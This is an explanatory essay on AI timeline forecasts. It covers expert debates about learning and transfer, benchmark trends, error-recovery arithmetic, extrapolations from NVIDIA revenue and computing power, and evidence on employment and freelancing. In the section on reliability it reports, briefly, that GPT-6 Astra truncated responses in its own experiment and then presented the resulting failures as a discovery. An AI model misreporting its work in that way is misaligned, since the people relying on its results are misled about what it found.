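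He concluded that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts, which is close to what the accountant described earlier does for one client. He also gave even odds that by 2032 AI could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

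Greenblatt, replying to Patel, also expected dramatic change around 2032 but thought human and machine learning differed only in degree. People at work mostly learn by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Reinforcement learning can do the same, but models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, though both weaknesses are shrinking. He thought extra training on past episodes would solve Patel's podcast problems, and that no company offered this as a convenient product because all had easier improvements to make. On programming tasks of a few hours, he said, models usually failed because they got confused, and a lack of learning explained little of the failure.

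Greenblatt also argued from computing power that AI would automate AI research before it learned as efficiently as humans. A human lifetime of thinking takes perhaps 3×10^23 operations, and he expected training runs of 10^27 FLOP soon, enough for about 3,000 lifetimes. With that much computing power, a system that used it as efficiently as the best humans to learn would become vastly superhuman almost at once. Kokotajlo also expected automated research to come first. He thought that once AI could do the coding, research would speed up so much that a learning method otherwise due in 2032 would arrive within the year.

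Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, called it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's basic learning abilities would work out how to make models learn on the job, a problem researchers have worked on for most of a century. He also noted that AI companies were paying for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. People don't need to rehearse every program before they start a job, so he reasoned that this practice would be pointless if the companies expected models to learn at work soon. This evidence is fairly weak, because a company might expect such learning in three years and still want a product that can use Excel now. Patel accepted that it makes sense to teach common tools once, in training.

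Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast in November 2026. In a new essay, he predicts that by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*. This is a higher standard than learning a job as well as an ordinary employee, and he now expects AI to meet it two years sooner.

Patel (2026) maintains his complaint about learning in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, where he says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, which are among the hardest in mathematics, but can't be his video editor. However, he now thinks AI could become very good at AI research while remaining worse than people at most jobs, because a computer can check many research results, such as how well a new model predicts text it hasn't seen. The research would then supply the missing abilities,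 a route he had called implausible eleven months earlier. One critic replied that most of the difficulty lies in finding measures that a model can't game.

### Transfer to unfamiliar work

Cotra and Erdil raised a related worry in *AI Timelines*. Cotra said that human brains evolved for hunting antelope on the savannah, yet the same brains build rockets and run companies. Language models handle unfamiliar tasks better than sceptics in 2020 had predicted, but much less well than humans do. She thought people had been too impressed by GPT-3's ability to learn from examples in a prompt. Given a few English sentences with French translations, GPT-3 would translate the next one, but it had already learned both languages in training, and the examples only showed which task the user wanted.

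Erdil mentioned reports that GPT-4 couldn't play noughts and crosses properly, although its training data probably included the complete solution. Readers who tried the game with GPT-4 found that it followed the rules but missed easy wins. The example is trivial, but Erdil expected the systems of the early 2030s to have similar gaps, which would matter when companies tried to use the systems to replace workers across the economy.

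Cotra answered that AI could manage without this kind of transfer. Models are trained on so much text about human professions that they need to learn less at work, and they can write down lessons and look them up later. Developers can also train them directly on a particular job. This answer is more convincing for AI research than for remote work as a whole. Developers can afford to train a model for one very valuable occupation, but 99% of remote jobs include thousands of small occupations, and each may need its own data. Cotra thought the lack of transfer would leave awkward gaps in what AI could do, which is partly why she found Erdil's slower scenario plausible.

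The participants agreed on a test in which developers train an AI to learn new video games, using platform games, visual novels and point-and-click adventures, and then give it a first-person shooter, a genre it has never seen. Erdil said he would probably move substantially towards the others' view if, by 2025, an AI could play the shooter decently after the equivalent of an hour's practice.

Nobody has run exactly that test, but the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) comes fairly close. It puts an agent into small games without instructions, and the agent must work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of the games. The Foundation reports that the best leading model scored about 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. Astra scored 99.9% the same day when run with software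 that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's context. Since the model was the same, much of its remaining difficulty was probably in keeping track of what it had already learned.

The rise from almost nothing in six months is evidence against the idea that transfer was barely improving. But small puzzle games are much simpler than a shooter, and developers had half a year to prepare for them. One participant in 2023 had anticipated this, saying that a sceptic should care a great deal about how similar the training games were. In November 2026 Patel still listed how quickly people master new games as one of the main ways they differ from AI.

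Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, expects that during 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games. He made that prediction in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), where he also gave 2040 as his median for full automation, down from about 2065 for the 99% question in 2023. Even with the earlier date, he doesn't treat success at games as a sign that full automation is close. Beating a game after any amount of training is also a weaker achievement than learning it in an hour.

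### Memory and exploration over weeks

In a comment on the 2023 dialogue, the software engineer Steve Newman argued that AI was very unlikely to be able to do 99% of remote jobs within four years. He gave the example of a software project that would take a skilled engineer a week. He said language models had no long-term memory beyond the text in front of them, so they couldn't keep track of the project's design as it developed. He added that they were trained to produce finished text in one pass, whereas such a project requires engineers to explore, draft, discard and revise. Programmers had built workarounds, such as searchable notes and prompts that tell a model to think in steps, but he expected these to be too rigid for messy work. He also saw no large supply of training data showing how people think through a week-long project.

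Newman knew from experience that brilliance at short problems isn't enough for engineering work. He had won two silver medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad while at school, and had been programming for nearly ten years, but he thought he would have been little use to an engineering team. He couldn't yet plan a project, organise a large codebase or work out the intent behind a badly written specification.

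Kokotajlo agreed that there would be no AGI without progress on both points. But he expected significant progress within one to three years, and thought the workarounds might be good enough after some tinkering. He argued that models lost track during long reasoning because nobody had trained them to reason at length, just as raw language models hadn't been useful chatbots until developers trained them for it.

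He was largely right about exploration. About a year later OpenAI released o1, the first of its "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When Patel read the reasoning of a successor, o3, he saw the model break problems down and abandon approaches that weren't working.

The evidence on memory depends on the type of project. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts Anthropic's claim in late 2025 that Claude had worked for more than 30 hours without help to build a workplace chat application. This is a company's claim about its own product, and 30 hours of an agent's time isn't the same as 30 hours of a person's. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives broader support. It estimates that AI's 50% time horizon is around 20 times longer on large, easily checked software tasks than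 on METR's tasks, whereas its author had expected a factor of four.

If that ratio applied to Claude Opus 4.6, its 12-hour horizon would become 240 hours, or six working weeks. METR's estimate for that model is very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives its range as 5 to 66 hours, but even 5 hours would become 100. AI therefore seems to have passed Newman's week-long mark within the four years, for one kind of software project.

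His argument was about ordinary work, though, where the results are much less impressive. He suggested measuring whether AI could independently complete 80% of the real tasks that take a given time for an engineer who already knows the code. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents had needed human intervention on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. By October the agents were succeeding at 35% of tasks of that length. If the same proportion needed help, they completed fewer than 18% on their own. Redwood likewise finds that horizons are shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies than on METR's tests.

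### Reliability over many steps

Longer projects give an AI agent more chances to make a mistake. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of finishing 100 independent steps without a mistake is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps, the chance is about 1 in 23,000.

Kokotajlo replied to this sort of worry in *AI Timelines*. An agent doesn't have to avoid every mistake, he said, provided that it notices mistakes and recovers from them. People work this way too, and a programmer's first attempt often doesn't run. If the agent makes a mistake on a fraction e of its steps, and catches and repairs a fraction c of its mistakes, its chance of getting through n steps is

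P = (1 − e(1 − c))^n

The table uses an error rate of 1%.

| Mistakes caught and repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

An AI agent that catches nine in ten of its mistakes can take on projects ten times as long with the same chance of success. A developer can therefore greatly lengthen an agent's time horizon by improving how well it checks its work, even if it makes mistakes as often as before.

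But the checking has to be reliable. If the agent also breaks one correct step in 200 by trying to fix it, the 90% in the table drops to 55%. The agent may also miss a mistake for the same reason it made it. In Epoch's test, GPT-6 Astra cut off the responses in its own experiment and then presented the resulting failures as a discovery. A program that tests the agent's work provides an independent check, which probably explains much of the difference between easily verified software and everything else.

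Having someone choose among several attempts can also raise the odds of success. If each attempt has a 37% chance of being right, five independent attempts have a 90% chance of including at least one that is. This is nearly useless if finding the right one takes as long as doing the work, but it helps when someone can recognise it quickly.

The assumption of independence also makes the simple calculation too pessimistic in some cases. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on nine projects in ten and gets one step in ten wrong on the other. Its average error rate is still 1%, but it completes 90% of projects, and retrying the failed ones hardly helps. In METR's tests, GPT-5 always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on others of similar length, which looks more like this pattern than like random errors. An employer could use such an agent if it knew in advance which projects the agent would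 fail.

Cotra accepted in 2023 that recovering from errors was the right approach and doubted only that it would be good enough within four years. She recalled that computer vision had seemed ready for self-driving cars five to ten years earlier, except in rare situations, and that handling those had taken larger models and a lot of engineering.

### A bet about machine-learning experiments

Soon after the dialogue, Kokotajlo and Erdil looked for something that only one of them expected to happen soon. Kokotajlo trained as a philosopher and doesn't program, but he had many ideas for machine-learning experiments. They asked when he would be able to carry out most of them with AI in place of engineers. He would design the experiments and interpret the results, and the AI would write and debug the code. Kokotajlo thought this would probably happen within four years, while Erdil thought it probably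 wouldn't happen within fifteen. Each agreed to move towards the other's position if his own prediction proved wrong.

The four years end in late 2027. AI already writes and runs experiments like this, so Kokotajlo looks likely to win on the coding. A non-programmer would find it harder to tell when a program runs but measures the wrong thing, as happened in GPT-6 Astra's experiment.

The bet is also easier than automating research, because a person still chooses the experiments. About a year after the dialogue, Kokotajlo made a more demanding prediction. He expected that by the end of 2025 AI would do extremely well on METR's RE-Bench tasks and write machine-learning papers by itself, though the papers would often be buggy and almost always unimportant. Perhaps two years later, it would do such research reliably. In November 2026, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important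 contributions to model training on its own, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Kokotajlo's estimated date for reliable research was still about a year away.

Cotra underestimated how fast agents would improve at programming tasks and overestimated how useful they would be to non-programmers. She had expected that by the end of 2024 a product would be able to book flights, make restaurant reservations and do simple shopping well enough for her to use it, and that this would happen before agents could do hour-long coding tasks. Instead, agents managed the coding tasks first. She said her timelines would have been as short as Kokotajlo's if the assistants had arrived too.

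### Whether to add time for unforeseen obstacles

Hofstadter's law is that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for the law. Cotra told Kokotajlo in *AI Timelines* that his timetable made little allowance for it, and Erdil thought the same of Cotra's.

Kokotajlo replied that the law describes the planning fallacy, in which people who imagine a project as a series of steps forget the steps that will go wrong. His shortest scenarios rested on a plan of that kind, so he allowed for the fallacy there. He could easily picture AGI in 2025, two years away, so he doubled the wait and said 2027. But he thought it was a mistake to do the same to a trend, because a trend already includes past setbacks. For example, people don't halve the slope of decades of steady improvement in computer chips to allow for surprises, since that slope already reflects past failed designs and late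 factories.

Erdil preferred to lengthen any forecast proportionally unless there was a specific reason not to, while Kokotajlo thought it was better to add about three years. The choice makes little difference for a two-year forecast, which becomes four years if doubled and five if three years are added. But a twenty-year forecast becomes forty years if doubled and only twenty-three if three years are added.

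Kokotajlo's argument is sound for the trend itself. METR's measurements since 2019 already include the effects of whatever went wrong at AI companies in that time, so adding a delay for similar problems would count them twice. But the past slope reflects only the kinds of obstacle that developers have already met, not new ones such as a shortage of chips or of useful tasks that a computer can mark. The trend also ends at a test score. Forecasters have to imagine the steps from there to an AI that does the accountant's job, so the planning fallacy applies to that part of the forecast.

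The record since 2023 fits this division quite well. Forecasters expected benchmark trends to slow down, if anything, but the trends sped up to an extent that Kokotajlo had given about a 4% chance, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Adding a delay to those trends would have made the forecasts less accurate. But the assistant products Cotra had predicted came late, and Kokotajlo admitted in the dialogue that he had committed the planning fallacy by assuming that at least one AI company would eagerly take the fastest route to AGI.

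Cotra separately argued that when the question is whether something will take more or less than four years, nearly all doubts about learning, robustness or companies' competence are reasons to answer "more", because there is so little room for it to happen sooner. Kokotajlo later replied that uncertainty should widen a forecast in both directions, so that a best guess of four years allows for two years as well as eight.

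### Forecasters who still expect a longer wait

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, goes further than anyone in the 2023 dialogue. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) reports his view that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. If he is right, the date of human-level AI depends on when researchers develop a different kind of system, and trends in language models are little help in predicting that. His view doesn't rule out a great deal of automation in the meantime, because software can replace many workers without having a mind like theirs.

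Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. Two months later, according to Twyman in *Daily AI Report from D.C*, he tried new coding agents and wrote that they were transforming his profession. The two views are compatible because programming is only one kind of remote work, and its results are unusually easy to check.

In 2023 Erdil gave poor transfer as one of his main reasons for doubting that AI would speed up research or the economy very much, but he now relies mainly on a different argument. When Patel asked him in November 2026 why he didn't expect superintelligence soon, he said he and Kokotajlo differed mainly over how much AI could accelerate AI research with a fixed supply of chips. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that such a feedback loop would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more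 than 50%. Kokotajlo accepts that current systems need far more data than people do to learn something new, but he expects such weaknesses to disappear quickly once AI does the research. Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gives a further reply in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He says that even an AI trained entirely inside a data centre, with no experience of ordinary workplaces, might have abilities that left people very little chance of competing with it.

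## Revenue, adoption and employment data

If AI takes over work that employers now pay people to do, employers should spend more on AI and hire fewer people. Forecasters can look for both effects without first deciding which abilities AI still lacks. So far, spending on AI has grown extremely fast, but any effects on employment are small enough that economists dispute whether they exist.

### Extrapolating NVIDIA's revenue

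Erdil based his April 2025 forecast for the full automation of remote work largely on the revenue of NVIDIA, which designs most of the chips that AI companies use. NVIDIA publishes accounts every quarter, and it sells to large technology companies and other data-centre owners as well as to AI developers. He preferred this measure because no benchmark measured the ability to do all remote work, and extrapolating the share of US income that goes to workers would put automation a century or more away. He thought people who expected full automation within a few years were extrapolating a trend without saying which one. They seemed to have in mind how impressive AI was, but nobody knows how impressive a system has to be before it can do all remote work.

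Erdil's threshold was $20 trillion a year, his estimate of what employers worldwide pay for work that people could do remotely. NVIDIA's revenue in the quarter to October 2024 was $35.1 billion, or $140 billion at an annual rate (NVIDIA, 2025). It would have to double a little over seven times to reach $20 trillion. At roughly one doubling a year, that gives his result of seven to eight years, or 2032 to 2033.

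However, he expected growth to slow. Since early 2023, NVIDIA's revenue had followed a straight line, with the annual rate rising by about $20 billion every quarter. Continuing that line would take about 250 years, which he considered far too pessimistic. But rapid growth had stopped before in the internet industry, where revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, and has doubled at most twice more since 2000 after inflation. So he chose a path in between, on which the growth rate falls by around 30% each time revenue doubles, compared with 50% on a straight line. His median for full automation was about 20 years, with around a 30% chance of it within ten.

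Erdil overstated his case when he wrote that the exact figure of 30% affects the date but not his broader conclusion, because any slowdown would put full automation decades away. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and seven are needed. The seven doublings take 26 years if growth falls by 30% with each one, 15 years if it falls by 20%, and ten years if it falls by 10%. A forecaster who expects a mild slowdown can accept his method and still expect full automation in the mid-2030s.

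### What has happened since

NVIDIA's growth did slow at first, with revenue in the quarter to October 2025 up 62% from a year earlier. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) gives $96.2 billion for the previous quarter, so annualized revenue rose by about $78 billion in three months, almost four times the $20 billion a quarter that Erdil had observed.

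NVIDIA's revenue grew 3.3-fold over the two years. It would have grown fourfold if it had doubled every year, and about 3.2-fold if it had doubled in the first year and then slowed by 30%. The total is therefore close to the slowing path, but growth sped up when he expected it to be slowing, which makes his forecast hard to score. Growth was 62% in the first year and 103% in the second, compared with 100% and then 62% on the slowing path. Since the question is how the next five doublings will go, the recent rate probably matters more than the total.

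Repeating his extrapolation with the latest quarter's revenue suggests that NVIDIA would reach $20 trillion a year in early 2032. Revenue of $115.8 billion a quarter is $463 billion a year, about one 43rd of that threshold, so it would have to double 5.4 times. At 103% growth a year, that would take a little over five years. The figures for the quarter to July, when revenue was about one 52nd of the threshold, give the same date.

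NVIDIA forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter, a rise of 12%, compared with 20% the quarter before. But its purchasing commitments to suppliers grew from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to October, mostly because it agreed to buy memory chips for several years ahead. Its managers evidently expect more growth, though they could be wrong, as many suppliers of internet equipment were in 2000.

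### Whether revenue has to match the wage bill

The threshold is the weakest part of this method because it assumes that when AI does all remote work, customers will pay about as much for it as they now pay people. If AI could do an accountant's job at a cost of a tenth of her salary, competition between several providers would push the price down towards that cost. All remote work at a tenth of today's wages would bring in $2 trillion, and NVIDIA's revenue is only about two doublings short of that.

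NVIDIA also receives only part of what customers spend on AI. The rest goes to electricity, buildings, other companies' chips, and AI developers' staff and profits. If NVIDIA received half of customers' spending, they would be spending $20 trillion when its revenue was $10 trillion.

Other considerations make the threshold too low. Cheap AI would create work that nobody does today, such as detailed monthly accounts for a market stall, so AI revenue could reach $20 trillion while millions of people kept their remote jobs. Revenue from chip sales could also reach the threshold too early, because companies buy chips before they have customers for them. Chip sales alone therefore can't show whether an economy is automating its offices or overbuilding data centres.

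The table gives the dates at which NVIDIA's revenue would reach three possible thresholds, starting from the quarter ending in October 2026. These dates are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Annual revenue needed | Growth stays at 103% a year | Growth at 82% a year, the average since October 2024 | Growth starts at 103% and falls by 30% with each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion | Late 2028 | Early 2029 | Mid-2029 |
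| $10 trillion | Early 2031 | Late 2031 | Late 2035 |
| $20 trillion | Early 2032 | Early 2033 | 2040 |

With a $20 trillion threshold and slowing growth, the projected date is 2040, which matches Erdil's current median. The choice of threshold affects the date about as much as the slowdown, which was the focus of most of his argument. With a $2 trillion threshold, slowing growth hardly changes the date because so few doublings remain.

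Revenue also measures use, not ability, so it gives too late a date for someone worried about what very capable AI might do.

### What AI companies earn

Customers' payments for AI are a more relevant measure than chip sales. In April 2025 Erdil estimated the AI industry's revenue at the low tens of billions of dollars a year, although buyers had spent about $100 billion on NVIDIA's chips in 2024. Profits from other businesses and money from investors covered much of the difference. Chip sales can exceed customers' payments for years, but not through another five doublings, because no investor could cover the gap at that scale. Growing from $30 billion in AI revenue to $20 trillion takes 9.4 doublings, two more than starting from NVIDIA's revenue at the time.

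The industry has since become much larger. Epoch AI's figures, given earlier, put the computing spending of Anthropic alone at an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But this spending reflects what investors and managers expect as much as what customers pay.

Figures for AI companies' revenue are also harder to use than NVIDIA's. Many are annual run rates, the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a company growing by 10% a month, the run rate in December is 60% higher than what the company earned that year. Adding companies' revenues together can also count the same money more than once. If a customer pays $100 for a programming tool, and the tool's maker pays $60 of that to an AI developer, the two companies' combined revenue is $160. Both problems matter when a forecaster compares the level of revenue with the wage bill, but they don't affect the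 growth rate if they inflate revenue by the same percentage every year.

### How much computing power the work would take

Erdil supported his forecast with a second argument, about the supply of computing power. He thinks the common assumption that AI does any task it can do far faster and more cheaply than a person comes from tasks that human brains are bad at. Moravec's paradox is the observation that many tasks that are hard for people, such as arithmetic, are easy for computers, while tasks that people do without effort, such as recognising objects or walking across a room, are hard for computers. The usual explanation is that brains had hundreds of millions of years to evolve to see and move efficiently, but almost no time to evolve to do arithmetic.

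AI's advantage should therefore shrink as it takes on tasks that suit the brain better. By his estimates, computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at work like searching the web and writing reports, which OpenAI's Deep Research agent does. Newer systems also use more computing power because they generate a lot of reasoning for each answer or action. He expects that AI will at first have no advantage on the last and hardest remote tasks, and will need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaces.

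He then asked when the world will have that much. He assumed a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, so all human brains together perform about 10^25. If chips keep improving at their present rate, a dollar will buy 3×10^20 operations in 20 years. Spending $10 trillion a year would then buy 3×10^33 operations a year, or about 10^26 a second, ten times the total for all human brains. At the end of 2024, all of NVIDIA's data-centre chips together could perform about 4×10^21 operations a second, equivalent to four million brains.

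These figures support a date about 20 years away only if AI has to match every human brain, but his argument was about the brains of remote workers. Suppose 800 million people, a tenth of humanity, do work that could be remote, and each works 2,000 hours a year. A computer can run for all 8,760 hours in a year, so AI would need about 1.8×10^23 operations a second to match them. That is 46 times the supply at the end of 2024, whereas matching all human brains would take 2,000 times that supply. If the supply doubled every year and all of it ran AI workers, matching the remote workers would take five and a half years and matching all human brains would take eleven. The 800 million is a guess, and companies also need chips for training, but counting all people instead of just remote workers adds years to the estimate.

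Erdil himself considered two objections. The first is that a company can train an AI once and then run as many copies as it likes, whereas every human has to learn separately. The second is that if computing power is scarce, companies will use it to replace their most productive workers first, so each unit of computing power should produce more than an average person. He answered that AI already had both advantages and that neither showed in its revenue. In early 2025 the world had AI computing power equal to a few million H100s, a widely used NVIDIA chip that performs about 10^15 operations a second. Dividing the industry's revenue by that number gives about $10,000 a year per chip, close to world output per person. According to Erdil, the figure hadn't risen since ChatGPT came out in 2022, although the models had improved enormously.

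Three things weaken this reply. Revenue per chip measures what customers pay, and competition can keep prices low enough that customers get most of the benefit of better models. Many of the chips were training new models or running experiments, so they brought in no revenue that year. The models of early 2025 also couldn't do whole jobs, and a model that can do half of a job may be worth much less than half the salary.

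The reply does show that his estimates from revenue and computing power are less independent than they first appear, since both depend on AI earning about as much per chip as it did in 2025. If each chip earns $10,000 a year, earning $20 trillion takes two billion chips, which perform 2×10^24 operations a second, a quarter of the figure for all human brains. If an AI worker running on one chip earned $100,000 a year, 200 million chips would be enough.

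Some later evidence supports him on cost. Agents passed more projects on the Remote Labor Index as their budgets rose from at most $30 to as much as $150 per project, and harder work used more computing power. But prices for a given level of ability have usually fallen quickly afterwards, so the first system able to do a job may be expensive for only a year or two.

### What firms report

Most surveyed firms have started to use AI, but few can measure a result. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) compiles several such surveys. One survey of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia found widespread adoption, with US firms ahead. Over the next three years, firms expect to increase their use of every kind of AI except text generation. Among individuals, reported use at work has mostly risen, although some recent surveys show a fall.

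The economist Nick Bloom, who advises the freelance marketplace Upwork, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives with his colleagues. Most reported little measurable impact from AI so far, Bloom said in a press release from Upwork (2026).

Adoption figures are a poor guide to automation because they count the firms that use AI without measuring how much work it does. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI in their business. A firm where one employee drafts emails with a chatbot and a firm that has handed its bookkeeping to an AI agent would both say yes. The share of firms using AI can therefore approach 100% with hardly any jobs automated, or stay flat while the firms that already use it automate far more. Questions about hours saved or jobs left unfilled would be more useful for estimating timelines.

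The Stanford lab also follows twelve indicators of what it calls transformation, an economy where machines replace labour so well that investment alone can drive explosive growth. In May 2026 it judged that two indicators showed strong evidence, three showed mild evidence and seven showed none. One of the two with strong evidence is capital owners' share of income, which was rising long before ChatGPT, so AI can hardly be the whole cause. One with mild evidence is computing equipment's share of firms' total equipment, which has only returned to its level of the early 2000s. Total factor productivity, the part of output that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain, shows no break from recent years. A break should appear there if AI were already doing a large part of the economy's work.

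### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most discussed evidence on employment also comes from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which uses records from ADP, a company that runs the payroll for one in six US workers. The lab follows a fixed group of 25,000 firms that employed 4.6 million workers with known occupations when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. It divides more than 730 occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, which is roughly the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could speed up a lot. It then compares employment changes by group and age.

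For workers of all ages combined, the difference is modest. Over the nearly three and a half years to April 2026, employment grew by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed. Among people aged 22 to 25, it shrank by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and grew by 2.0% in the least exposed, which left a gap of about 18% by the end of the period. For example, employment fell substantially among young software developers and customer-service workers but rose among young home health aides.

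An 18% gap among young workers barely affects total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the sample. If about 38% of them were in the most exposed group, the same share as among workers of all ages, the gap equals about 0.5% of all jobs.

The lab also compared occupations where people mostly delegate whole tasks to AI with those where they mostly work with it. Employment of young workers was weaker where delegation was common, but had no clear relation to how much people worked alongside AI. We would expect this pattern if AI were replacing junior staff. Interest rates or a general slump in hiring would explain it less easily.

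Other economists have not settled whether AI caused the decline in hiring young people. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab summarises their work fairly, including findings that count against its own. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger find that junior employment falls sharply in US firms that adopt AI compared with firms that don't. Humlum and Vestergaard find the same pattern by age in Denmark, but it is unrelated to whether a firm encourages its staff to use AI. The Budget Lab at Yale finds little relation between exposure to AI and total employment, and Johnston and Makridis find that employment rose in more exposed sectors. Tucker finds that some of the decline in hiring young people may have begun before ChatGPT.

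Lambert and Schindler find that junior hiring has declined in jobs exposed to AI, but that remote work can explain the pattern. The occupations most exposed to AI are mostly the ones people can do from home. Employers may have become reluctant to hire beginners they would have to train over video calls, which would reduce the number of young workers in these occupations even if AI had no effect. The Stanford researchers say the pattern they found remains after they account for remote work. Because AI exposure and remote work overlap so much, it may never be possible to separate their effects cleanly using payroll data alone.

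European data on vacancies look worse. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) reports on an indicator from the credit insurer Coface and a French research group, the Observatory for Threatened and Emerging Jobs. The indicator uses job vacancies registered in France to compare occupations within the same sector. By the third quarter of 2026, each extra ten percentage points of exposure to AI went with 12.4% lower growth in vacancies since ChatGPT's release. The figures were 10.8% in Germany and 10.2% in Sweden. French vacancies in several groups of occupations, including accounting, were 20% to 35% below the level suggested by trends in their sectors. The shortfall was about as large for jobs that required more than four years' experience as for entry-level jobs.

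Vacancies should fall before employment does, because a firm can leave a post empty without dismissing anyone. The European figures could therefore be an early sign of a decline that will later appear among experienced workers in the payroll data. But the French decline began in the third quarter of 2023, when the best model available was GPT-4, which failed half the time on software tasks that take a person four minutes. Such a system is very unlikely to have been replacing experienced accountants. Some employers may have stopped hiring because of what they expected AI to do, and something other than AI may have affected the same occupations. The Coface researchers don't claim to have isolated the effect of AI.

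### Freelance work

Freelance markets should react to AI sooner than ordinary employment, because a client who hires someone for a three-day project can try AI for the next one without dismissing anybody or reorganising a department. Hui, one of the researchers behind an early study of Upwork, says in WashU Olin's *Study* (2023) that they chose the platform because "there is little friction in this marketplace."

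According to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*, a study of 1.4 million job posts from July 2021 to July 2023 found that posts for easily automated work fell by 21% relative to posts for manual work after ChatGPT's launch.

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, studied what clients look for when they hire, using data on 49,610 Upwork freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They converted each freelancer's profile into numbers that represent its meaning, then trained a model to use the profile, ratings and posted hourly rate to predict how many contracts each freelancer would get. They measured how much each kind of information contributed to the predictions, and compared how those contributions changed after ChatGPT's release in kinds of work more and less exposed to AI.

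In the kinds of freelance work most exposed to AI, information about skill and experience became about 7.8% less important in predicting who got hired, relative to work with no exposure, and price became about 1.1% more important. Both effects were growing at the end of the period. Demand also moved from expensive freelancers to cheap ones. Siddiq and Zhang interpret this as commoditisation. If AI lets a beginner produce nearly what an expert does, clients have less reason to pay for the expert.

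SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), a blog post about the paper, reports that demand in the exposed categories fell by about 7%, and that by the final year cheaper workers were winning 7.9% more contracts than expected from the earlier trend. The true fall in demand may be larger, because the sample leaves out anyone who closed their Upwork account before March 2026, and people who lost all their clients are the most likely to have done so. The study also uses profiles as they stood in March 2026, so clients in 2022 may have seen different ones.

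The effect on cheaper freelancers is ambiguous evidence about timelines. Clients are still hiring people, and AI seems to be making some of those people more useful. Clients who no longer care who does the work may be close to trying AI alone, but they might also keep hiring cheap, AI-assisted freelancers for a long time because someone has to check the results.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* describes a study that OpenAI and Upwork published in November 2026 on the work AI creates. The most detailed figures available come from MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026). AI-related fixed-price projects had budgets about 52% higher than other fixed-price projects in the same kind of work and the same month. AI-related hourly contracts involved about 41% more hours in the first 90 days than other hourly contracts, but their advertised rates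 were only 1.5% higher.

Clients are therefore buying bigger projects when AI is involved, but not paying much more per hour of a person's time. Upwork did announce in July that freelancers who do AI work earn 34% more per hour than those who don't. Much of that gap probably comes from the kinds of work they do, since it nearly disappears when the joint study compares advertised rates within the same kind of work.

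The joint study doesn't estimate what the market would have been without AI, only how AI-related projects compare with others, so it can't show whether the new work makes up for the work that has gone. Both companies also have an interest in finding that it does. Upwork's financial forecasts are more informative because investors will hold its managers to them. PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* (2026) reports that the company cut its 2026 revenue forecast from $760–790 million to $730–750 million, and that the new forecast assumes faster automation by AI. The cut is about 4.5% at the midpoints, and part of it comes from changes to Google's search results that send Upwork fewer clients.

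### Distant ability or slow adoption

Small effects on employment fit two very different accounts of AI's abilities. One is that AI still can't do most jobs. The other is that it could do many of them already, or soon will, and employers haven't caught up. In both cases the amount of work automated is

share of work AI could do × share of that work employers have handed over

If AI has taken over 5% of remote work, it may be able to do only 5% and employers use it for all of that, or it may be able to do 50% and employers use it for a tenth of that. In the first case, further effects should come only as fast as the models improve. In the second, employment could fall for years without another advance in AI.

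Rising demand makes both harder to detect, because workers such as the accountant may take on more clients and keep their jobs. If that were happening across the economy, output per worker would rise quickly. Productivity figures don't show this yet, so rising demand is probably not the main reason employment has held up.

A forecaster can separate the two accounts by comparing places where the same AI is available but the obstacles to using it differ.

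| Where to look | If AI can't yet do the work | If employers are slow to adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance projects of a kind that AI passes in tests | Clients try AI and go back to people | Human hours fall quickly, well before employment in firms |
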